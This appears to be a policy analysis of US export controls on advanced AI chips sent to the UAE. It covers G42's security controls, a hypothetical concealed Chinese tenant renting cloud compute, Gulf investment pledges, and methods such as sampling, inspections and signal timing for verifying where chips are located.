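### What G42 has built and what it has announced

G42 has published only brief headings for the controls in its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), but their usual meanings in the industry are clear enough:

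- Physical and logical access controls limit who can enter a server hall and who can log in to the machines.
- Personnel screening and authorization mean that employees must pass a background check and get permission for specific tasks.
- Continuous monitoring and logging produce a record of entries, logins and changes to the system.
- Segregation separates the regulated chips from G42's other computers, and users with permission from those without it.

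G42 says these controls align with US cybersecurity standards, including the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of more than 1,000 security controls. US federal agencies choose a low, moderate or high baseline from the catalog depending on what they need to protect. G42 did not name a baseline, and its claim to follow the catalog's principles is weaker than a claim to have passed an assessment against it.

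The RTE's screening and access rules are best suited to stopping a dishonest employee or an intruder, but a tenant using a false name is a paying customer with a valid login. Logging might expose the tenant, but only if someone reviews the records and suspects that the name is false.

In February 2026 G42 announced a larger system, which The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* described as an effort to reassure Washington. Its main part is a "common operating picture", a military term for a single current view that everyone involved can share. G42 wants this view to show continuously where each advanced US chip is, who controls it and what authorized use it serves. The system would verify the chips' location, include safeguards that match US export controls, and give regulators a channel to the company.

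G42 also plans to track the use of the chips cryptographically at the "token level", a term it did not define. A token can be a piece of text that a language model processes, or a digital credential that authorizes a task. Counting pieces of text would help measure how much a customer uses a model, while credentials could tie each job to an approved account. Either way, cryptography could show that nobody had altered a record after the system wrote it, but not that the customer had given its real name when it opened the account.

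It appears that the RTE is operating, at least for the first chips, and that the common operating picture and the cryptographic tracking are still plans. G42 described the RTE's controls in the present tense and the rest as something it "intends" to do. In September, Avellar and Grunewald still described the new framework as under development. The RTE's status is not entirely clear, because when Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, promised in July to keep it, he said "we are still going to implement what we designed", according to The National, which could mean it was not yet in place. G42's first chips had arrived two months earlier, so he probably meant that the controls would continue.

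G42 promised to share the information through "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities" but did not name the authorities or specify whether they would get a live feed or occasional summaries. The difference matters because G42 could leave a suspicious customer out of a summary, while an official with direct access could look up any account. Before July 2026, BIS could have made direct access a license condition. For G42's new chips, that access now depends on the company's agreement, at least until April 2027.

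Al Kaissi attributes the phrase "gold standard" for the RTE to the US State Department. G42 had used the phrase in February, and he repeated it in July. He justified it by citing the American role in designing the RTE and the RTE's coverage of both diversion and access. The due diligence that Jacob Helberg of the State Department described to Congress in February was about G42's ties to China.

These are reasons to think the design is good, but they provide little evidence about how well it works, and the US government is not a fully independent judge of controls it helped design. Neither G42's announcement nor Al Kaissi's reported remarks mention an outside audit or a test in which specialists tried to rent chips under a false identity. Such a test would be cheap to run and would show whether the vetting catches customers who hide who they are, which matters most for remote access.

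### A concealed tenant with 5,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese AI developer secretly controls a drug-discovery company in Dubai. The company rents 5,000 GB300 processors from an Emirati cloud operator for 90 days, and the developer uses them to train a language model. Running around the clock, the chips provide 5,000 × 90 × 24 = 10.8 million chip-hours without leaving the data center.

Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for converting such a rental into the amount of calculation, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP):

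FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A GB300 can do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the tenant gets 40% of that in practice, the total is about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is four times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks. It is enough to train a capable model, though the largest American training runs use considerably more.

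Whether the rental would be illegal depends partly on its date. Before July 2026, the operator's license conditions might have prohibited it. From July 10 to November 18, an operator with license-free status could probably have rented the chips to the Chinese developer openly for a commercial model. At a site with 70,000 chips, the developer's 5,000 would have provided about 7% of the computing power, below the 50% at which BIS now says the older control applied. Since November 19, the rental has needed a license, because the 5,000 chips total 270 million TPP, more than 22 times the limit.

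The operator would have several records of this tenant:

| Record | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and location checks | Every chip in its place | Everything about the tenant |
| Customer file | A registered drug-discovery company | The Chinese developer, if the ownership papers are false |
| Bills and payments | 10.8 million chip-hours and the account that paid | The source of the money, if it came through another company |
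| Allocation logs | Which chips the customer had and when | What it computed and for whom |
| Power and utilization readings | Weeks of heavy, steady use, typical of model training | Who owns the model |
| Login and data-transfer records | Where connections seemed to come from, and any large downloads | The user's real location, if the traffic went through a relay |

An auditor can't identify the Chinese developer from any single record unless the developer was careless about its payments or logins. The most promising lead comes from comparing records. For example, at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the customer's bill for 10.8 million chip-hours would be $32.4 million. If the customer had 12 employees, no published research and no obvious source of income, the auditor would want to know who was paying.

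That comparison is essentially the line-of-business check. Avellar and Grunewald rate it low, which means an adversary with moderate resources can defeat it alone. The developer could defeat it by giving its front company a website, a few real scientists and a plausible account of its investors. The check would still catch a carelessly built front company, and it requires no access to the customer's data.

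Compute provisioning audits get a medium rating. The cloud operator collects its allocation logs and billing records, calculates how much computing each customer used, and checks the sum against the total hours it billed. It reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The audit would certainly reveal a customer that had used 10.8 million chip-hours. But the customer needs the chips for only 90 days, so it could finish training and leave before the operator filed its report. For a rental this large, monthly reports would be much more useful.

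The developer could also divide the work among several accounts, though it would need 23 front companies to keep each one below 223 chips. The rental would still be illegal, because BIS counts the companies' computing power together, but each account would look unremarkable. If the chips were training one model, however, they would have to exchange data constantly across the 23 accounts, and an operator that looked at its network traffic would almost certainly notice. Several smaller jobs with different cloud companies would be harder to spot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as American banks do to detect fraud.

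These ratings are based on two researchers' judgment, not tests. The only methods they rate high, such as on-site inspections, are for checking where chips are. An inspector who visited during the rental would find all 5,000 chips in the right place.

The ratings also depend on who is lying. In this example the front company deceives an honest operator, so the logs are accurate and useful to an auditor. A complicit operator could relabel the account as internal research before anyone saw the records. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or the chips' owner. To catch a dishonest operator, BIS would need evidence from elsewhere, such as bank records, a whistleblower or the intelligence agencies.

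### Monitoring without reading customers' data

An operator could catch more concealed tenants if it inspected what they were computing. Many honest customers would refuse inspection. A bank's data includes its clients' accounts, a ministry may be processing classified documents, and an AI developer's model weights may be its most valuable property. American developers would have more reason to object at a G42 site, given Sheikh Tahnoon's role in the Emirati government.

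Protecting customers from the operator also makes some of them harder to check. Confidential computing can hide a concealed tenant's model from the site's administrators just as well as it hides OpenAI's. The US government wants Gulf data-center operators to protect American models and detect Chinese ones, but an operator that inspected every machine to find Chinese models would also expose the American ones.

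The usual approach is to monitor how much computing a customer uses without inspecting the content. A provisioning audit requires only the customer's name, chips, hours and bills. Power readings can help distinguish training from everyday use, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users. However, a big scientific simulation can look much like training, so the readings can give the operator a reason to question a customer but can't prove what the chips are being used for. They also can't show whether the exception for recommender systems applies, because that depends on whether a system ranks content or generates it.

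An operator could spare most customers detailed checks by reserving them for anyone who rents more than, say, 200 of the newest processors. Few banks or ministries need that many, and those that do could agree to an audit in their contracts. A determined Chinese developer would then try to stay just below the limit on each of several accounts, so the operator would still have to look for accounts that seemed to be working together.

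In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give American companies "legal clarity", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill is aimed at American providers, so it could help Microsoft report a suspicious tenant in Abu Dhabi but would probably do little for G42. G42 would also have a commercial reason not to report, because doing so could deter its "sovereign AI" customers.

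An independent auditor could reduce this conflict by checking customers' names and usage, telling BIS whether the operator was within the limit, and identifying a customer only when there were signs of a violation. Avellar and Grunewald favor using accredited auditors for much of this work, partly because BIS has too few staff to do it alone. But BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. G42 could hire an auditor now, but it would choose what the auditor looked at and decide whether the US government saw the results.

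## Matching investment in the United States

In 2025, the UAE made two promises to invest in the United States. In March it pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, spread across the whole economy. In May it agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Only the May promise links computing capacity in the United States to capacity in the UAE.

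Neither promise became a condition of the July 2026 rule. In the Federal Register, BIS cited Emirati investment as a reason for the rule and added that license-free access would not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". But the rule would let G42 keep receiving chips until April 2027 even if Emirati funds invested nothing more in the United States. Before July, the Commerce Department could withhold licenses for the UAE until it saw investment, and it reportedly did. It can still withhold licenses for Saudi Arabia in this way.

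### What the Gulf states promised

The Emirati ambassador described the May agreement less precisely than the White House did. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) wrote of "dual investments": a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for digital infrastructure in the United States. He did not give the size of the US investment.

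The $1.4 trillion pledge is broader, covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). Holland and Maccioni pointed out in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* that the White House did not explain how the UAE would reach the total. Some of the deals it listed were also old. An Emirati energy company had announced its commitment to a Texas gas project in 2024, under President Biden. The only completely new item seemed to be an aluminum smelter, which the company behind it had wanted to build for several years.

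Purchases may also count toward the pledge. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as covering both investment in the United States and purchases from it. On that reading, an Emirati airline's order for Boeing jets would count.

Saudi Arabia's pledge mixes the two in the same way. In May 2025 President Trump announced a $600 billion Saudi commitment to invest in the United States. The deals named in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, which are only a selection, add up to about $283 billion:

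- About $163 billion is American sales to Saudi customers, including nearly $142 billion of military equipment and services.
- Another $80 billion is technology spending "in both countries" by six companies, five of them American.
- About $40 billion is investment wholly or largely in the United States. Half of it is a plan by the Saudi company DataVolt for AI data centers and energy infrastructure.

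In November 2025 the Saudi crown prince raised the kingdom's total pledged investment in the United States to "almost $1 trillion", according to the White House. Saudi Arabia has not publicly promised to match its own data centers with data centers there.

### Matching a 1-gigawatt site

If Stargate UAE reaches its full 1 gigawatt, with about 350,000 Blackwell chips worth around $30 billion, what matching investment would the UAE have to show in the United States?

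If investment is measured by electrical power, the American site would need a gigawatt to match the one in Abu Dhabi. That would make it "as large" but not necessarily "as powerful". A gigawatt could run about 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling. By the TPP score in the export rules, those chips would have about 40% less computing power in total than the Blackwells in Abu Dhabi. The White House's wording seems to require a match in both size and computing power, so a one-gigawatt site running H100s would need newer chips or more electricity.

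Bloomberg's sources described a different test, in which the UAE matches the value of its chip shipments with investment, dollar for dollar (republished by NDTV as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE*, 2025). The UAE would then have to invest $30 billion to match the chips in this example. If it had to spend the money on data centers, $30 billion would not pay for an equal site, because a data center also needs buildings, cooling and a power supply. If any investment counted, the UAE could meet the test with gas pipelines and add no computing power.

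The words "invest in, build, or finance" raise another problem, which is how much of a project the UAE can claim when it pays for only part of it. The answer changes the total a great deal:

| Emirati contribution | If the whole site counts | If only the Emirati share counts | If only the Emirati share of new capacity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 builds and owns a new 1 GW site | 1 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW |
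| An Emirati bank lends 20% of the cost of a new 1 GW site | 1 GW | 0.2 GW | 0.2 GW |
| MGX buys 10% of a company that already runs 1 GW | 1 GW | 0.1 GW | 0 |

Emirati officials seem to prefer the most generous method of counting. In June 2026 they said "the UAE and its partners" had committed to build 5.7 gigawatts of new US computing capacity, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ‘ahead of schedule’ to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026). That is more than the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. If the Emirati share of those projects averaged 20%, however, it would come to 1.14 gigawatts, enough to match Stargate UAE but not the campus's other 4 gigawatts.

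It also matters whether the partners would have built the sites anyway. MGX became a founding investor in OpenAI's American Stargate project in January 2025, two months before the $1.4 trillion pledge and four months before the data-center commitment. Its money may well help build large data centers in Texas, but if the UAE counts them as matching investment, it gets credit for something it had already decided to do.

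The published wording has no deadline either, so the matching US investment could come before, alongside or years after the Abu Dhabi campus. In June, Emirati officials expected 500 megawatts of the campus to come online by the end of 2026. A strict year-by-year match would require about the same capacity in the United States by then. That is a modest demand, but matching the full 5 gigawatts would require ten times as much.

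### Could the UAE afford $140 billion a year?

The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge comes to $140 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, or about a quarter of the country's annual output of roughly $550 billion. Before the war with Iran, the IMF (2025) projected growth of 5% for 2026, which would add less than $30 billion to output, about a fifth of one year's share of the pledge.

The figure looks even more ambitious when compared with past investment. SelectUSA (2026), the Commerce Department's investment-promotion program, puts the total value of Emirati direct investment in the United States at $31.7 billion in 2020 and $35.3 billion in 2024. The UAE would have to invest $140 billion every year, about four times the 2024 total. That is 60% of the $232.2 billion that all foreign investors together spent to acquire, establish or expand US businesses in 2025, according to the Bureau of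 Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States* (2026).

Direct investment figures leave out most of what a sovereign wealth fund buys, such as government bonds and small stakes in listed companies, because direct investment generally means owning at least 10% of a business's voting shares. Abu Dhabi's funds have far more money than one would expect from the UAE's annual output. In February 2026 the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* put Emirati investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion. BIS repeated that number in the July rule but called it "foreign direct investment". That label is probably a mistake, since the number is about 28 times the Commerce Department's own figure for direct investment.

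Based on the embassy's figure, the promise may also be easier to keep. If $1.4 trillion is the total value of the holdings the UAE wants by 2035, and it already has $1 trillion, it needs only another $400 billion, or $40 billion a year. Rising share prices could supply part of that without any new investment. The White House described a "10-year, $1.4 trillion" framework that would increase existing investments, which sounds more like new money but could also mean total holdings.

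Matching the chip shipments would cost much less than $140 billion a year. Even if the UAE imported 500,000 of the newest chips annually, the highest number reported from the negotiations, the chips would cost about $43 billion at the prices in this example. The Commerce Department could therefore insist that the UAE fully match the chip shipments without expecting it to fulfill the larger pledge.

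### How investment affected the licenses

The first explanation for the delay after May 2025 was security. In July, American officials were holding up the deal because they feared the chips could reach China, according to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Emiratis might have to accept new terms before the deal could go ahead.

By October, the Journal was reporting a different obstacle. According to TipRanks's summary of the story, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had supported the agreement at first but now wanted the Emiratis to finalize their American investments before his department authorized the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was reportedly frustrated by the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* noted conflicting accounts of whether Lutnick was to blame.

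Later that month, news broke that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the licenses came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, but would not give the value of the chips or the investment. Bloomberg's sources expected the timing of further licenses to depend partly on the UAE's investment plans.

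The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied the link. A spokesperson said only that the department was "fully committed to the transformational US-UAE AI partnership deal".

The hold may have been less strict than these reports suggest. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reports that Microsoft's licenses were approved in September, so at least one American company had permission while the Journal's sources were still complaining about the delay. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested that the administration might simply have had "bandwidth issues". Still, the October licenses were probably connected to Emirati investment, as several separate accounts report.

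The evidence of a matching-investment requirement is weaker for G42's approval in November. According to Pietsch, the Commerce Department's conditions covered security and reporting but not investment. The department may have settled any investment terms privately.

In March 2026 the department came closer to acknowledging the link. Responding to a leaked draft of a worldwide chip rule, it described its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, in which both countries had agreed to invest in the United States, as the model for future exports. It was discussing how to formalize that approach, according to Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis. But it soon withdrew the draft, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The July rule for the UAE contained no investment requirement.

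### What the Gulf states have bought and built

Emirati investors have made many large deals in the United States since May 2025. Only some of them add computing capacity:

| Investment | Status | Does it add US computing capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion by a consortium that includes MGX | Completed | Only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have |
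| 51% of the chip company Altera, bought by MGX and Silver Lake | Completed | No |
| Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, co-led by MGX | Completed | Indirectly, if Anthropic spends the money on US data centers |
| $1.375 billion funding round for the data-center company Crusoe, co-led by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala Capital | Completed | Probably |
| Core42's sites in New York and Minneapolis | Partly running, with more planned | Yes |
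| $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma | Planned | No |
| DataVolt's $20 billion Saudi plan | Announced in May 2025 | Yes, if DataVolt builds it |

The prices in the table are for whole transactions. MGX contributed much less than $40 billion to the Aligned purchase because it shared the cost with BlackRock and others.

Core42's projects fit the data-center commitment most clearly, because an Emirati company is installing and running the machines. It is expanding its Lake Mariner site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, and in May 2026 it signed a 20-megawatt lease in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. That totals 80 megawatts, equal to 40% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. Core42 also has clusters elsewhere in the country. Part of the money is not Emirati, since the company secured $550 million from the British bank HSBC in June. The White House's wording would probably allow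 this, because Core42 is still the one building the capacity.

The totals that Emirati officials and business groups quote are much harder to assess. In May 2026 the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council counted more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" announced over the previous year. Its list includes $65.5 billion in Boeing orders by three Emirati airlines, $60 billion of oil and gas production in the UAE, and a $100 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. These items alone exceed $100 billion, so the council must have left some out or counted them at less than face value. Khaleej Times then reported the total as money the UAE had "invested" in the United States.

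On June 5 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official responsible for the economic framework, met Lutnick to review a progress report. The report put the UAE "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). Neither government published the targets. If the first-year target was an even $140 billion, the council's $100 billion would have fallen short, even with the aircraft. So the target was probably lower, or the two governments counted things the council did not.

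In October Al Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He listed projects but did not show how they added up to that total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026). One project was a satellite venture that the partners had not yet formed.

### A security condition or a price?

The data-center match can be defended on security grounds. If each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi comes with another in the United States, the Gulf cannot draw computing capacity away from America, and the most sensitive work can stay under American law. Emirati owners would also have valuable property that US courts and agencies can reach. Sheikh Tahnoon might be more reluctant to let chips go to China if doing so put billions of dollars of Emirati assets in the United States at risk.

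The first half of this argument holds only if the investment adds capacity. Buying shares in Aligned does not keep anything in the United States that would otherwise have left. A new American site would not necessarily stop Chinese companies from using its chips either, because BIS's remote-access rule does not apply to data centers in the United States.

The second half is stronger, but it depends on what the Emiratis own. US authorities could easily reach Core42's machines in New York, and freezing them would mostly hurt Core42. Freezing MGX's share of Aligned would be more complicated because American investors own part of the company too. The UAE's investments also give it influence in Washington, since the companies and states that receive the money would lobby against a breakdown in relations. Stakes in AI developers could also bring Emirati investors closer to the technology the security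 conditions are supposed to protect.

Critics worry that the demand for investment is really commercial, and that a country willing to meet it will get easier security terms. The leaked draft from March 2026 gave this worry some support. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring investment in US data centers *or* security guarantees, which suggests that one might substitute for the other. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the rule could help stop chips from reaching China. But he told Alper and Nellis that its worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted bargaining leverage over allies.

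The original negotiations with the UAE raised a similar concern. At one point before President Trump's visit, the United States planned to approve up to about 100,000 chips a year, not 500,000. Some officials told Bloomberg that the United States did not get enough in return, especially on China, and that the May agreement lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions.

Supporters can reply that Washington asked for both money and security. The investment plans helped American companies get their licenses in October, but G42 still had to wait, and its approval came with security requirements. Asking for investment can also be useful in itself. The chips are scarce, and it is reasonable for the United States to want something in return besides Nvidia's profits.

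This answer is convincing for the 2025 licenses. It is less convincing for July 2026, when BIS cited Emirati investment as one of its reasons for no longer requiring a license, which usually contains the security conditions. BIS had other reasons, including the UAE's help against Iran and its export-control system, so investment may not have been decisive. But investment is not a substitute for security, because a new data center in the United States does not help anyone find chips that go missing in the UAE.

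### Who checks the pledge

No independent auditor is publicly known to check either Emirati promise. The closest thing to a review was the June meeting between Lutnick and Al Mubarak, who had negotiated the economic framework and so had an interest in calling it a success. In his 2025 statement, Al Otaiba promised regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments for the security controls in G42's Regulated Technology Environment, but nothing similar for the investments.

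Official statistics can provide a rough check. If Emirati companies bought or built $140 billion of American businesses in a year, the Bureau of Economic Analysis should record a very large increase in direct investment. But its figures arrive months later and leave out loans by unrelated banks, small shareholdings and aircraft orders. A low figure would not prove that the UAE had broken its commitment, because no published definition of the commitment excludes these items.

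The data-center commitment would be much easier to audit, because data centers are large, they need permits and grid connections, and their owners usually know how much power they use. The two governments could publish a list of the American sites they count toward the commitment, with each site's working capacity, chip generation, opening date and Emirati share. Anyone could then compare the capacity of those sites with the capacity in Abu Dhabi.

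## Checking that the chips are where they should be

In July 2025, while the UAE was still waiting for chip licenses, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed the fear that smugglers would take Gulf chips to China. He told a round table in Pennsylvania that the newest racks were about 2.4 meters tall and weighed 1,600 kilograms, so it would be "very easy to see" if someone moved them. He said Washington only had to "send an inspector to a data centre and they can count the racks", according to Combs in *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*.

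At that time, BIS could have required such visits in every Emirati license, and it can still require them for Humain and QAI. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register does not require G42 or any other listed company to admit an inspector.

### What a rack count proves

Suppose G42 or Humain has received all 35,000 GB300 chips that the Commerce Department approved for it in November 2025. At 72 chips to a rack, they fill 486 racks, with eight chips left over. Someone with access to the building could count the racks in an hour or two. If only 480 are there, 432 chips are somewhere else and the operator has to explain why.

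Sacks was right that a count would catch a large theft. But the size of the racks is less reassuring than he suggested, because one weighing more than 1,500 kilograms has turned up in China. A Shanghai company put up a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan and gave its serial number in the paperwork, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. It is unclear how the rack got there, and nothing links it to the Gulf.

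A rack count also leaves several things open:

- whether each rack still holds all 72 processors
- whether the machines are genuine, and the same ones the buyer received
- whether the racks will still be there next month
- who is using them

The inspector also needs a number to compare the count with. The 35,000 is only a maximum, and the size of G42's first batch is not public. License applications and export filings show total shipments, but not what an operator has today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS has even less information about G42's newer chips, because it no longer gets license applications for them, and a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi normally needs no US export filing. BIS would have to ask Nvidia or the server maker for its sales records.

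The best public example of a large chip count is Nvidia's search for the chips it sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the US is investigating over possible smuggling. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia gave US officials a list of eight data-center operators whose sites it had checked, but two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

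Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie at a hearing on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed denies smuggling. Outsiders can't settle the argument because Nvidia has not said how many chips it found. Nvidia had also sold the chips it was counting, so it had a strong interest in finding them.

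Electricity provides a rough cross-check on where chips are. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred. That mismatch is a good reason to investigate. At a Gulf site with 35,000 chips drawing about 100 megawatts, meter readings would also show if half the chips were gone, but not if 1% were, because a 1-megawatt change is within the normal variation in demand.

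### How many chips to check

An inspector who wants to find smaller losses has to check individual serial numbers. Checking all 35,000 would take weeks, but a random sample can be nearly as good. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of discovering that at least one is missing. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of chips that are missing.

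Out of 35,000 chips, 1% is 350, or nearly five racks, and 0.1% is 35, or about half a rack. BIS's remote-access rule suggests a detection target between the two, because its limit is equivalent to 223 of Nvidia's B300 processors. Checking about 470 chips would detect a loss of that size with 95% probability and, at five minutes per chip, would take one person about 39 hours.

These figures hold only if the inspector picks the sample from a list of the serial numbers of the chips delivered to the site. If the inspector walks around the hall and picks machines there, a missing chip can never be in the sample.

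The sample also has to be spread across many racks. Three hundred chips drawn at random will sit in roughly 220 different racks, and inspectors have to go to each one and open it. Checking every chip in five racks would be faster and would cover 360 chips, but if the missing chips all came from five racks somewhere in the data center, the chance of picking at least one of those racks is only about 5%.

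At a larger site, the same number of checks can miss a larger loss. Stargate UAE would hold about 350,000 Blackwell chips at its full capacity of 1 gigawatt. Three hundred checks would still find a 1% loss there, but 1% would be 3,500 chips. The inspector would need about 3,000 checks to detect 350 missing chips.

Chips also leave data centers for innocent reasons, which complicates very thorough checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year. An inspector looking for 35 missing chips would need good repair records to tell stolen chips from broken ones.

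### Documents, visits and video

Counting is only one part of verification. Avellar and Grunewald compare six methods of checking a chip's location that they think the United States could put into practice within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Staff time, which software could reduce |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Travel and skilled labor |
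| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Secure cameras and their installation |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time on both sides |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Shipping, secure storage and trained embassy staff |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for the chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |

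A high rating means the researchers judge the method hard to evade, even for a well-funded buyer with links to a state.

The auditor picks some chips at random and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data center. The invoice, purchase order and end-use statement should name the same parties, quantities and destination as the license or other authorization. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

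Inconsistencies in shipping papers can be revealing. The Straits Times describes a 2025 shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai whose product code and price of $264,108 per unit matched computing servers, but whose customs description did not. But people can forge documents, and the trail gets hard to follow once resellers are involved. The trail should be shorter in the Gulf, where the buyers are a few large, well-known companies. Even there, shipping papers cover the chips only until they arrive, and most of the danger comes afterward.

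**On-site inspection.** A proper visit takes more than a count:

1. The operator sends the inspector a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the arrival records and the names of the staff who will act as guides.
2. The inspector confirms who the guides are, counts the racks and looks up a random sample of serial numbers.
3. The inspector tests whether the machines work and examines their labels for signs of tampering.
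4. The inspector takes photographs that record the time and place, and writes a report on any discrepancies.

The third step became more important in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three men connected to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that inspectors saw replicas in place of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a further safeguard, in which a running chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. Their high rating makes sense for a visit that includes these tests, but it should be lower for one in which someone only counts racks.

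Inspections are also the most intrusive method on the list. The inspector does not need to read anything on the machines, but every extra visitor to a server hall is a security risk, including for American developers that keep model weights there.

Auditors can check chips by video, using either fixed cameras that watch a server hall continuously or a walkthrough in which an employee carries the camera and an auditor elsewhere gives directions. The main risk with both is fake or prerecorded footage, which AI has made easier to produce. An auditor can reduce this risk by controlling the video connection and asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can also be placed so that each is in view of another. Video would be especially useful in the Gulf when war makes travel dangerous.

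The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled ones at missile test stands in Iraq in the 1990s. But in the 1980s the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Similarly, even a perfect inspection of one Abu Dhabi data center would reveal nothing about an undeclared building. The July 2026 rule lets G42 receive chips without tying them to particular addresses, so BIS would first have to find out which buildings to inspect.

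### Asking for chips back

BIS could also pick a serial number and ask the owner to produce the chip. Under the proposal, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm that it was genuine, then return it. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. A chip that was secretly in China would probably not arrive in time, and a late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

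The method would let American officials check Emirati chips without entering an Emirati data center. They could do this at the embassy in Abu Dhabi or the consulate in Dubai, although both would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, but they don't name a Gulf state. BIS would also have to build a registry of chip serial numbers and owners.

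They expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the normal replacement of faulty chips, but that is true only of a small program. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1% of the 35,000 chips, BIS would have to request 300, nearly twice as many as the operator would replace in a year because of faults. If BIS requested 30, the chance would fall to about 26%.

Newer hardware also makes returns harder. The replacement study covered older chips, which technicians can remove from a server fairly easily. In a GB300 rack, the processors share circuit boards and liquid cooling, so a technician would probably have to take out several to send back one. Random returns might therefore work best when used occasionally and without warning to support other checks.

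### Timing the signal

The cheapest continuous check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

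distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. It is probably closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay.

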